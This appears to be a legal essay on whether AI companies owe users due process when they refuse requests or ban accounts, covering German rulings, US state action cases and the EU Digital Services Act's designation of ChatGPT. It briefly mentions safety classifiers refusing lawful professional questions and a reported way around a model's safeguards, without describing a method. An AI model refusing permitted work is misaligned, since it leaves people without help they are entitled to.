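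Using equality as the basis has a deeper problem. The fan complained that the club had singled him out from everyone else who wanted to watch the match. A classifier that blocks questions about virology generally blocks them for everyone. The rule may harm a virologist far more than other people, and repeated refusals may make the service useless for professional work, but the company has excluded a subject rather than a person. The stadium order gives the virologist little help because it restrains arbitrary exclusion but leaves organizers free to decide what they offer.

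The 2021 rulings offer a closer parallel in one respect, because they cover single posts as well as accounts. Facebook has to tell users about each removal, if only afterward, and has to reconsider if they object. But a user who is refused an answer is asking the company to produce something new, not to keep up a post that the user wrote for others to see. The duty to notify carries over better than the other duties. Under the rulings' logic, a term that allowed hidden downgrades, such as those Anthropic first planned for Fable 5, would be hard to defend, because users would not know that they had anything to object to. Reasons and a fresh decision for every refusal would be harder to require, particularly where the model declined on its own and nobody recorded any grounds.

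Equality could still become relevant to refusals if Anthropic's account trust signals affect which requests pass. That would be much closer to the football case. A low trust rating would be an unfavorable judgment about the user personally, possibly based on mistaken facts, and the user might never learn of it. The rating would also carry over between requests. A right to know about it and correct it would require one hearing for each disputed rating, a far smaller burden than a hearing for each refusal.

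## The view that constitutional duties bind only the state

Under the state action doctrine in American law, private parties owe constitutional duties only when their conduct counts as the government's. A German judge can weigh a banned user's rights against the company's freedom to run its business, but an American judge must first decide whether the Constitution applies to the company, and it almost never does. The wording of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments supports the doctrine, and many American lawyers also defend the distinction between public and private on its merits.

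### The case for the line

Defenders of this view mainly argue that it protects private freedom. The Constitution protects private people and organizations as well as restraining officials, and that protection covers their choice of whom to deal with and whose speech to carry. In the US Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a dispute about public-access television, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the state-action doctrine "protects a robust sphere of individual liberty". His examples included grocery stores that put up community bulletin boards and comedy clubs that hold open mic nights. If letting other people speak brought these owners under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government, they would have to accept everyone or stop. Associations have a similar interest, since a church that had to meet constitutional standards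 whenever it expelled someone would lose some control over its membership.

A related argument is that if constitutional duties bound private bodies, judges would have to set procedures for every club, clinic and software company that turned someone away. To enforce due process, a judge must decide how much notice is enough, what evidence a decision maker needs and who counts as impartial. Judges already do this for welfare offices and public schools. If they did it for private bodies too, their mistakes would be hard to undo, whereas legislators can write a duty for one industry, exempt small firms and repeal the duty if it works badly.

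Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, want courts to apply the Constitution to some AI companies, but they also describe two assumptions behind the orthodox view. The first is that government has the most power over people's rights and so the most responsibility for them. The second is that ordinary regulation and lawsuits for damages can deal with private wrongdoing. They quote Frederick Schauer, who wrote that "governmental power is, in general, more to be feared than nongovernmental power".

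For AI companies, the strongest reason to apply constitutional duties only to the state is probably that a court cannot easily treat a company's bans as state action for due process alone. A banned user could also invoke the First Amendment, and the court would have to consider whether Anthropic's rules on erotic chat or fabricated news sites would be lawful if Congress had enacted them. Some probably would not be. A user who wanted only notice and a hearing would thus invite judges to rewrite the company's rules as well. The German courts avoid this because they weigh each side's rights and can require fair procedures without changing the rules.

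The argument from freedom is less persuasive when the company serves much of the public and only has to explain its decisions. Kavanaugh's store owner had to choose between hosting everyone and hosting no one, but a company that had to give reasons for a ban could still ban anyone its rules covered. The argument therefore shows that the Constitution is a clumsy way to impose procedural duties, but not that those duties would do much harm to a company like OpenAI.

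### When a company does the government's job

According to Kavanaugh, private conduct can become state action when the private party performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels the conduct, or when the government acts jointly with the private party.

The leading case on public functions is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its houses, streets, sewers and shops, and paid a deputy sheriff to keep order. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on a sidewalk there when the company told her that she needed a permit and would not get one. She refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespass. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The majority reasoned that because people used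 Chickasaw like any other town, its owner could not govern it free of the First Amendment. It added that the more an owner opens property to the public for the owner's own advantage, the more the rights of the people using it limit the owner's rights. Read broadly, that principle would cover a chatbot open to anyone with an email address.

*Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974) is the closest precedent for a user banned by an AI company, because it was a due process claim about losing a service. After a Pennsylvania utility cut off her electricity over unpaid bills, Catherine Jackson argued that it owed her notice, a hearing and a chance to pay first. The company had at least a partial monopoly, and a state commission regulated it in detail. The Supreme Court still held that the disconnection was not state action. It reasoned that supplying electricity was not something only governments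 had traditionally done, and that regulating a company does not turn its decisions into the state's.

Four years before *Jackson*, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a city must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Losing electricity could be just as hard on a household. The cases came out differently because the city made the decision in *Goldberg* and a private utility made it in *Jackson*. After *Jackson*, a banned ChatGPT user would have to explain why losing a chatbot calls for more constitutional protection than losing electricity.

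*Halleck* again narrowed the circumstances in which constitutional duties bind a private body. New York City had chosen Manhattan Neighborhood Network, a private nonprofit, to run the public-access channels on a cable system. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film accusing the network of neglecting East Harlem. The network broadcast it, received complaints and temporarily suspended Halleck. After a further dispute with the staff, it barred both producers from all its services and facilities. They sued under the First Amendment and lost five to four.

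Kavanaugh's majority found that private cable companies had run Manhattan's early public-access channels, so the function had never belonged exclusively to government. More generally, private owners have always hosted other people's speech. The city's choice of the network resembled a license or a contract, which many private firms hold. State rules required the network to provide free airtime, first come, first served, but the majority rejected as "entirely circular" the theory that heavy regulation makes a company a state actor.

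Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the majority had decided a different case. In her view, the city had acquired the channels for the public and hired the network to run them, so the network "stepped into the City's shoes". Her approach would subject more government contractors to constitutional duties. But she accepted that a store owner may remove a customer for expressing unwelcome views. The government did not commission ChatGPT as a public forum, so her approach would not help its users much either.

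### Joint action and coercion

*Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.* (1982) shows how a private party can become a state actor by calling on officials for help. An oil company sued the operator of a Virginia truck stop over a debt and told the court that he might dispose of his property to avoid paying. A court clerk issued a writ and a sheriff executed it, which froze the property before the operator had been heard. About a month later, a judge lifted the writ because the company had not justified it. The Supreme Court held that the operator could sue the company for violating due process because it had acted jointly with the officials. Using the state's procedure and officers to seize his property was enough to establish joint action, without proof of a corrupt bargain.

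The officers' role was decisive. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), a warehouse threatened to sell a woman's belongings, stored there after her eviction, to cover its charges. State law permitted such sales, but no official took part in them, and the Supreme Court found no state action.

De Gregorio complained that platforms can enforce their own rules without going to court. Under *Flagg Bros.*, that same independence oddly keeps constitutional duties from binding technology companies. OpenAI doesn't need a sheriff to close an account, because it can do so by changing something on its own servers.

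The remaining way to attribute a private decision to the state is to show coercion. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing home residents in New York challenged decisions to move them to facilities that offered less care, and sought notice and a hearing before any transfer. The state licensed the homes, paid most of the residents' bills through Medicaid and supplied the form on which doctors assessed them. The Supreme Court held that the transfers were private decisions because the doctors had made them on medical grounds. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave so much encouragement that the law must treat the choice as the state's own.

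Maria Vullo, the defendant in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers. The gun-rights group alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and indicated that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it into punishing someone else's speech. The suit was against Vullo rather than Lloyd's. A person whom a company excludes under government pressure may therefore have a good claim against the official and none against the company.

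### From YouTube to chatbots

Prager University (PragerU), a conservative media company, tested these rules in court over YouTube's restrictions on its videos. YouTube had tagged several dozen of its short educational videos as unsuitable for Restricted Mode, a setting that screens out mature content, and had barred advertisements on some of them. PragerU used YouTube's internal appeal, but some of the restrictions remained, according to a summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020). It sued in 2017, arguing that YouTube was so large and so open to the public that it had become a public forum (National Law Review, 2020).

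The Ninth Circuit unanimously rejected the argument. Following *Halleck*, it held that YouTube remained a private forum however many people used it, and that the internet did not change the state action requirement. Platform size, which Celeste treats as a reason for constitutional duties, therefore had no legal effect. In May 2022 a federal judge dismissed Donald Trump's suit over his Twitter ban on the same ground, explaining that the plaintiffs' only hope was to show that Twitter was "in effect operating as the government" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made such suits harder still by treating platforms' curation of their feeds as the platforms' own expression.

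Users of AI models are in a weaker position than PragerU was. Suppose a safety classifier blocks a toxicologist's lawful question. Answering questions about poisons has never been a job for government alone, since private teachers, publishers and consultants do it too. The comparison with Chickasaw fails because its residents had to cross company property to reach the post office, and OpenAI's users do not. Even if the toxicologist relied on the model every day, that dependence would not make its supplier a state actor under *Jackson*.

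Joint action fails as well, because no official takes part in an ordinary refusal. Officials do become involved when OpenAI reports a user to the police, but reporting a suspected crime does not normally make someone a state actor. The Constitution limits what the police do next. As for coercion, the companies write most of their restrictions themselves. A law requiring AI companies to have safeguards against chemical weapons would probably not change the result, provided it let them decide which questions to block, as the doctors in *Blum* decided which patients to move. A court-ordered ban, as in *Doe v. OpenAI*, is different because a judge has exercised state power against the user.

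Even a user who established state action would still have to show a loss of life, liberty or property, the only interests due process protects. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* had a property interest because a statute entitled them to payments. A paying subscriber might have a property right in the rest of the month's service, but a free user probably loses no property when a chatbot declines to answer one question.

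### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The best test of government involvement so far is the export control order of June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security without giving specifics, and its ban on foreign nationals applied even to those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had watched a demonstration and thought it exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official instead blamed the company's response to problems with the release.

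The controls lasted about two and a half weeks. Shortly before they ended, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, the German broadcaster DW reported. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security weaknesses, work on standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

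The order plainly coerced Anthropic into cutting off foreign customers, since it left the company no lawful way to serve them. The case is harder for American customers, who lost access although the order did not cover them. The government could argue that the company chose to shut them out, and cite *Ciraci v. J.M. Smucker Co.* (2023), a suit against a food company that sold to the federal government. Bradley's *Smucker's Out of a Jam* (2023) explains that an executive order required certain contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and that four Smucker's employees sued after the company refused them religious exemptions.

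A federal appeals court ruled for Smucker's. It reasoned that the order had left the company to decide which exemptions the law required, so the government had not coerced the refusals. Obeying a general law also did not make Smucker's a state actor. "To be regulated does not make one a regulator," Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a free-market legal group.

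Anthropic had far less choice than Smucker's. Turning the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply unless Anthropic could check its customers' nationality that same evening. A court could fairly attribute the whole shutdown to the government.

That would not have helped most users. Their claim would have been against the Commerce Department, because Anthropic could not lawfully restore what the department had forbidden. Foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke the US Constitution. Americans would have faced the rule from *Bi-Metallic* that a measure applying to a whole class of people does not entitle each of them to a hearing. Anthropic had the best claim to notice and reasons, because the letter had singled it out.

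The promise to report malicious activity could matter for longer than the order did. If Anthropic bans someone under its own policy and then informs the government, the ban remains a private decision. It would not be private if officials supplied the names or agreed with Anthropic in advance whom to exclude. Crawford and Schultz cite an appeals court ruling that a plaintiff can prove joint action through "a deliberate, previously agreed upon plan". They also note that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, can apply to a private party who searches on the government's behalf. A user whose conversations Anthropic examined at an official's request might therefore have a stronger claim about the search than about the ban.

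### Pressure over what models say

Governments can also influence a model's answers without cutting anyone off. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models federal agencies buy. A developer that wants federal contracts might retrain its model for all users. A private user who disliked the new answers would have trouble proving coercion, because the government was acting as a customer and the developer could have declined the sale. Under *Blum* and *Halleck*, public money and contracts are not enough on their own to make a private company a state actor.

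If an official threatened to investigate a company unless its model stopped discussing a subject, the case would be much closer to *Vullo*. Users might then sue the official over information they could no longer get, but they would need to show that the threat caused the refusals. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard that is. Social media users in that case objected to the Biden administration's pressure on platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating and the plaintiffs had not tied their particular losses to the government. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

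Tracing a cause would be even harder with a language model. A platform's staff may have emails about a deleted post, but a trained model's refusal to discuss an election may result from thousands of training examples, without anyone having decided on that answer. Timing alone would not prove much either. Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the export controls came after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Someone might suspect retaliation, but the government offered a security reason, and a court would want evidence that this reason was a pretext.

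### AI companies that work for the government

Crawford and Schultz argue that some AI companies should count as state actors because of what they build for public agencies. Their best example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan began using in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and data from employers or other agencies, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days to reply. Many questionnaires never arrived, and others went to dormant accounts. If the claimant did not answer, or answered yes to even one question, the system recorded the claim as deliberate fraud. The agency then demanded repayment with penalties and interest, and could seize tax refunds and garnish wages.

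The system made more than 22,000 fraud findings, and 93 percent of them were wrong, according to legislative testimony that Crawford and Schultz cite. Claimants sued the agency's staff and the private firms that had helped build and run the software, arguing that the firms were state actors too.

The judge agreed, first in 2018 on the claimants' allegations and again after both sides had gathered evidence. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how closely two of the firms had worked with the agency. Their employees sat beside state employees, used state email addresses and had a state official as an informal supervisor. Lawson acknowledged that a company does not become a state actor merely because it depends on public contracts. But here the state and the firms had together developed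 the process that denied people a hearing. One firm said it had only done what the agency told it to do, a defense the court had rejected in a 2021 opinion, comparing it to "just following orders".

On appeal, the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) ended the case against the agency's supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. That requirement protects officials, and Lawson had held that it does not protect private firms, so the appeal did not overturn his finding that the firms were state actors.

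Crawford and Schultz generalize from cases like this. In their view, a vendor whose system decides who committed fraud, or recommends which children to remove from their families, is performing the official's function, not just supplying a tool as a seller of word processors does. A private doctor under contract to a prison similarly performs the state's duty to treat prisoners. They would hold both the vendor and the agency to constitutional standards.

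This argument is persuasive, but it applies to few of the decisions at issue between AI companies and their users. Crawford and Schultz exempt general-purpose AI, so an agency that used an ordinary Claude subscription to draft letters would not make Anthropic a state actor. If Anthropic built a system to decide benefit claims, the claimants would have constitutional rights against the company, but a programmer it banned from Claude would not, because Lawson's test requires a close connection between the state and the particular action being challenged. A public school that configured a chatbot and gave every pupil an account would be a harder case. If the company locked out a pupil at the school's request, the school would owe the pupil due process, and the company might be a joint participant.

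### Fair procedure without a constitution

Courts in common-law countries, where judges develop much of private law, have sometimes required private bodies to use fair procedures without declaring them to be the state. California has gone furthest. Professional societies for orthodontists rejected Leon Pinsker, a dentist who practiced orthodontics, because he was professionally associated with a dentist who lacked the required training. In 1969 the California Supreme Court held that the societies could not reject applicants arbitrarily, because membership was a practical necessity for an orthodontist who wanted a full career. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the court let the rule behind the rejection stand but ruled for Pinsker because he had not had a fair chance to respond. A society must tell applicants why it proposes to reject them and let them answer,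 but it can design its own method and need not hold a formal trial.

The court called this "fair procedure" to distinguish it from constitutional due process. Because the duty comes from judge-made law, a court can require notice and a chance to respond without also applying the First Amendment. Treating an AI company as a state actor would bring in both due process and the First Amendment, which makes that route awkward.

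*Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000) extended the doctrine to a business. The insurer MetLife had removed an obstetrician, Louis Potvin, from its lists of preferred doctors. His contract let either side end it without cause. When he pressed for an explanation, MetLife mentioned his history of malpractice suits but refused him a hearing. Potvin said that other insurers then dropped him too and that he lost most of his patients. The court held that an insurer owes fair procedure if it is so powerful that removal significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practice in the area. Such an insurer cannot rely on a clause allowing termination without cause. The court left the lower courts to decide whether MetLife had that much power.

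Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in California, and their users could try to build on these decisions. A casual user would fail because the doctrine protects people's livelihoods, not their convenience. A programmer would have to show that losing one company's models seriously damages an ordinary programmer's ability to work, which is difficult while competitors offer similar models. A security researcher whom Anthropic turned away from its Cyber Verification Program would have a more promising claim because, like Pinsker, the researcher applied for a professional standing that others in the field hold. If full access to the best models became a practical necessity in security work, the researcher could argue that Anthropic must give a reason for the rejection and a chance to reply. The program's selectivity weakens such a claim under the German stadium order but need not defeat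 it in California, since the societies that rejected Pinsker were also selective.

No prominent decision has applied *Pinsker* or *Potvin* to an online service, and users who sue over bans have mostly relied on other theories. Meghan Murphy sued Twitter for breach of contract, broken promises and unfair competition after it permanently suspended her for posts that violated its hateful conduct policy. A California appeals court rejected all three claims in 2021. According to the legal-information site Justia, the court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from liability for editorial decisions about content that other people create. The court also found that Twitter had expressly reserved the right to act as it did.

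A fair-procedure claim against a social network would probably meet the same defense, since it would also challenge the decision to remove a user's posts. It is less clear whether an AI company could use Section 230. A model's answers are not obviously content that somebody else created. And when OpenAI bans a person for prompts that only its own systems have read, it is not deciding what to publish. A judge could conclude that the statute does not cover such a ban, and the user could then argue *Potvin* on its merits.

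English courts have reached a more modest result through contract law. In *Braganza v BP Shipping Ltd* (2015), the chief engineer of a BP tanker had disappeared at sea. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, he had died through his own wilful act. BP's inquiry concluded that he had probably killed himself, and the company refused to pay his widow. The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three to two. It held that a party with power to decide something under a contract must consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones, much as a public authority must, and may not reach a conclusion that no reasonable decision maker could reach. BP's evidence was not strong enough to support a finding as grave and unlikely as suicide.

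*Braganza* does not give anyone a right to a hearing, but a company that has to defend a decision in court must be able to show its reasoning. Anthropic's policy lets it act if it suspects a violation, a kind of judgment that an English court could review. A company whose system flagged an account and then rejected the appeal within a minute, as some ChatGPT users reported in November 2026, might struggle to show that it had considered what the user wrote. But English judges have generally not applied the *Braganza* limits to a plain contractual right to terminate, so a company could protect itself by reserving a broader power, subject to consumer law on unfair terms.

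In *Highwood Congregation v. Wall* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court refused to review a religious congregation's decision to expel a member. The elders of a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation had expelled Randy Wall, a Calgary real estate agent, for drunkenness and for verbally abusing his wife, because they decided he was not sufficiently repentant. Members then shunned him. Wall said that the procedure had been unfair and that he had lost his many clients among the Witnesses, and he asked a court to review the decision as it would review a government agency's.

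All nine judges refused to intervene. They held that judicial review is for bodies that exercise state power, and that no one has a freestanding right to fair procedure from a private association. A court may step in only to protect a legal right, for example one arising from contract or property. Wall had no contract with the congregation and no legal right to keep its members as customers. The judges added that courts should not decide religious questions such as whether a sinner has repented.

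A Californian doctor could therefore demand a hearing over lost income, while a Canadian estate agent with a similar loss could not. The religious setting explains part of the difference, since people's interest in choosing their fellow worshippers is much stronger than an insurer's interest in choosing its doctors. The rest reflects a disagreement about whether economic harm is enough to justify a procedural duty. A Canadian whom OpenAI banned would at least have a contract, the terms of service, which Wall lacked. But OpenAI wrote those terms, and a user who wanted more procedure than they provide would need a statute.

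## The view that legislatures should impose the duties, as the EU has begun to do

A legislature can order companies to explain their bans without anyone having to decide whether those companies resemble governments. The European Union required this of online intermediaries in 2022 through the Digital Services Act (DSA), and on August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the law's most demanding tier. The DSA may not help ChatGPT users much when they are banned or their requests are refused, because legislators designed it for companies that carry what other people write.

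### The case for a statute

One argument for legislation is that courts are slow and decide only the dispute before them. The Bayern Munich supporter who lost access to stadiums in 2006 waited until 2018 for his ruling, and German lawyers still cannot be sure how much of it applies to chatbots. A statute can specify in advance which companies owe a duty, to whom and from what date. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) list legal certainty among its aims, because member states had begun to pass diverging laws about the same companies.

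Legislators can also vary duties by company size, which judges find difficult. If the constitution requires OpenAI to hear people before banning them, it is hard to explain why it doesn't require the same of a start-up with five employees. The DSA exempts most micro and small enterprises from the duties on online platforms, and it reserves the most expensive duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That threshold, about a tenth of the EU's population, is a convention, but a company can count its users, whereas it cannot easily predict whether a court will decide that it has a "structural advantage".

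The DSA also provides regulators, which matters because few people will sue over a lost account when the loss is usually smaller than a lawyer's fee, even if the company has made the same mistake many times. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise ordinary providers, while the Commission supervises the largest and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Regulators can be slow, and they may act on few complaints. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) describes the Commission's case against the shopping platform Temu, which ended in a €200 million fine two years after the Commission designated it a very large platform. Germany's coordinator acted on only 1.3 percent of complaints in its first year.

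Someone who believes that constitutional duties bind only the state can support all of this. The approach has a different weakness because a statute depends on its definitions. The European Parliament and Council wanted "technology neutral" requirements, but they built the DSA around companies that transmit or store information from others. They settled the text in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

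The legislators also told member states not to add national requirements on matters the DSA covers. If ChatGPT falls within the DSA but outside the DSA's duty to give reasons, EU law might prevent a national parliament from filling that gap.

### Which duties fall on which services

The DSA applies to three basic kinds of "intermediary services" with users in the EU, wherever the company is based. A mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, transmits information. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores information "provided by, and at the request of" a user. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes this information available to the public at the user's request, as a social network does. Platforms have additional duties on top of those that apply to all hosting services.

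| Kind of service | Duties that matter most to a refused or banned user |
|---|---|
| Every intermediary service | A contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools (Article 12); clear terms, notice of significant changes and due regard for fundamental rights (Article 14); yearly reports on moderation, with an exemption for small firms (Article 15) |
| Hosting services | A way to report illegal content (Article 16); a statement of reasons for restrictions (Article 17) |
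| Online platforms | An internal complaint system (Article 20); outside dispute settlement (Article 21); a warning before suspending people who frequently post manifestly illegal content (Article 23) |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Risk assessment, mitigation, independent audits and access to data for regulators and researchers (among the duties in Articles 34 to 40) |

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act resembles a statutory version of *Lüth*. Companies must apply their restrictions in "a diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* (2023), an article in the *German Law Journal*, suggests that Article 14 may yet fulfil its "revolutionary potential". Companies must also describe their moderation tools and complaint procedures in their terms,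 but Article 14 does not expressly entitle anyone to reasons or a reply.

Article 17 requires a host that restricts a user to explain, by the time the restriction takes effect, what it has done and for how long, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which term it believes the user broke and why, and how to contest the decision. The explanation must be specific enough for the user to contest the decision effectively. OpenAI's ban email of December 2025, which mentioned only "activity" that its policies did not permit, would fall well short. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, the duty covers all hosting services, not just platforms. It does not include a hearing before the restriction, and in that respect is weaker than the German Facebook rulings of 2021, which required advance notice of an account block.

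Under Article 20, a platform must let users complain electronically and for free for at least six months after a decision. It must reverse the decision if the complaint shows that the user did not deserve it, and explain the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". Some ChatGPT users suspected that software alone rejected their appeals in November 2026. If they were right, OpenAI would have broken this rule wherever it applied.

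A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The body normally has to decide within 90 days, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, but the body cannot force the platform to comply. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services whose decisions the centre reviews, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but none of the six is an AI assistant.

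Article 23 obliges platforms to suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after warning them and considering how often they did it, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. The article does not require a warning before a platform bans someone for posting lawful content that breaks the platform's own rules.

The duties on the largest services, by contrast, concern harm across the whole service, including harm to fundamental rights. They give individual users no claim about their own cases.

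### The designation of ChatGPT

Until August 31, 2026, the Commission had designated only two very large online search engines, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. ChatGPT became the third, based on OpenAI's own figures. The company had reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025. In April 2026 it raised the figure to about 159 million (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The Commission's list gives 159.1 million and notes that the Commission has not endorsed OpenAI's counting method. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026. These figures count only people who use the search feature, not all ChatGPT users.

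In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission briefly reasons that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The DSA's definition supports this, since it covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites and that return results "in any format", which can include a written answer as well as a list of links.

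Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, had argued for the same conclusion in February. They would also treat ChatGPT as a search engine when it has no access to the web, because the model has absorbed information from much of the internet and people use it for the same purpose as a search engine. This is harder to reconcile with the text of the DSA, because a model that answers from its training is not searching websites, and the DSA counts as active users of a search engine only people who see information "indexed and presented" on its interface.

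The additional duties begin four months after the European Commission notified OpenAI. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while PPC Land put it at the end of December and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) put it at the end of November. ChatGPT already had the general duties of a search engine before the designation.

A company can contest a designation in the EU courts. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that Amazon and Zalando have done so. The EU's General Court ruled against both in 2025, in cases that concerned online shops. A challenge over ChatGPT would raise the newer question of how the definition of a search engine applies to generative AI. No court had ruled on that question when Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued for designation in February 2026.

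Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, says that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less willing to exclude such conversations, because the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions and OpenAI must assess risks from the service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. Both articles relied on the Commission's announcement because the full decision had not yet been published.

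This disagreement matters less for a banned user, because even if the designation covers every conversation, it adds only the duties in Articles 34 to 40. The protections this user needs are in Articles 17 and 20, which depend on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service or an online platform.

### Whether a banned user is owed reasons

The Digital Services Act defines search engines as intermediary services but does not specify whether they are conduits, caches or hosts. If a search engine is not a host, it need not give a statement of reasons under Article 17, and if it is not a platform, it need not run a complaint system under Article 20. This omission causes few problems for people who search on Google, because they don't need an account, but ChatGPT's users can lose saved work and paid subscriptions.

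Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a host as well as a search engine. Users provide prompts, and OpenAI stores them so that people can return to old conversations and the model can keep track of new ones. They consider using the service an implicit request for storage. Users who build custom GPTs make the request explicitly by uploading instructions and files. A similar conclusion appears on Verfassungsblog, based on ChatGPT's storage of users' feedback. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite an earlier opposing argument by Hacker and colleagues, that users of a language model hardly provide the information because the model produces the text.

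Hacker and colleagues' argument is right about the answers, as Lorente and Gardhouse accept, but it does not settle the status of the prompts. Someone who uploads files or returns to a year-old conversation relies on OpenAI to keep it, much as a cloud storage customer does. Storage is incidental for someone who asks a single question in a temporary chat and mainly wants an answer. The argument for hosting is therefore weaker for temporary chats, but fairly strong for the long-standing accounts whose owners have the most to lose.

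OpenAI already behaves as though some hosting and platform duties apply to it. It offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which binds only hosts. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, the company states that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not specify which ones. In its general enforcement policy, *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, OpenAI says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons", whereas Article 17 would require it to do so.

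A reporting form does not guarantee a reply, either. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used the form to report 20 of ChatGPT's answers about self-harm and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, the company answered one report within two weeks and did not say which. The test was small, and the harmful answers may not have been illegal, so it does not prove a breach of the DSA or show how OpenAI treats banned users. But it is a reason not to assume that a procedure works because a help page describes it.

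Platform law protects companies from liability for what users upload, and The Next Web warns that treating ChatGPT as a host might extend that protection to what OpenAI's own model writes. A court could avoid this by reading Article 6 closely, since it protects a host only for information that a user provided. ChatGPT could therefore count as a host for users' prompts and files while OpenAI remained responsible for the answers.

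Users might object more to Article 18, which requires a host to report its suspicions to the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. OpenAI's own policy on contacting the police requires the risk to be imminent, but Article 18 does not. If OpenAI counts as a host, it could therefore have to report more of its users in Europe, as well as explain more of its bans.

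Even for a host, Article 17's duty to give reasons would not cover every ban. It applies when a company acts because the information a user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. OpenAI would therefore owe an explanation to someone it banned for requesting malware. But if it banned someone because software had linked their account to a previously banned one, it could argue that Article 17 does not apply, since the ban was not based on anything the user wrote. A ChatGPT user who reported such a ban in November 2026 needed an explanation more than most banned users do, because they knew nothing of the other account.

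Article 20 is harder to rely on because it applies only to platforms, which by definition make information available to the public, and most conversations are private. Lorente and Gardhouse think custom GPTs usually qualify, since anyone registered with ChatGPT can find and use the public ones. They think links to shared conversations do not, because ChatGPT has no public directory of them. If OpenAI removed a GPT from its store, the developer would then have a statutory right to complain, but a subscriber banned for private prompts might not.

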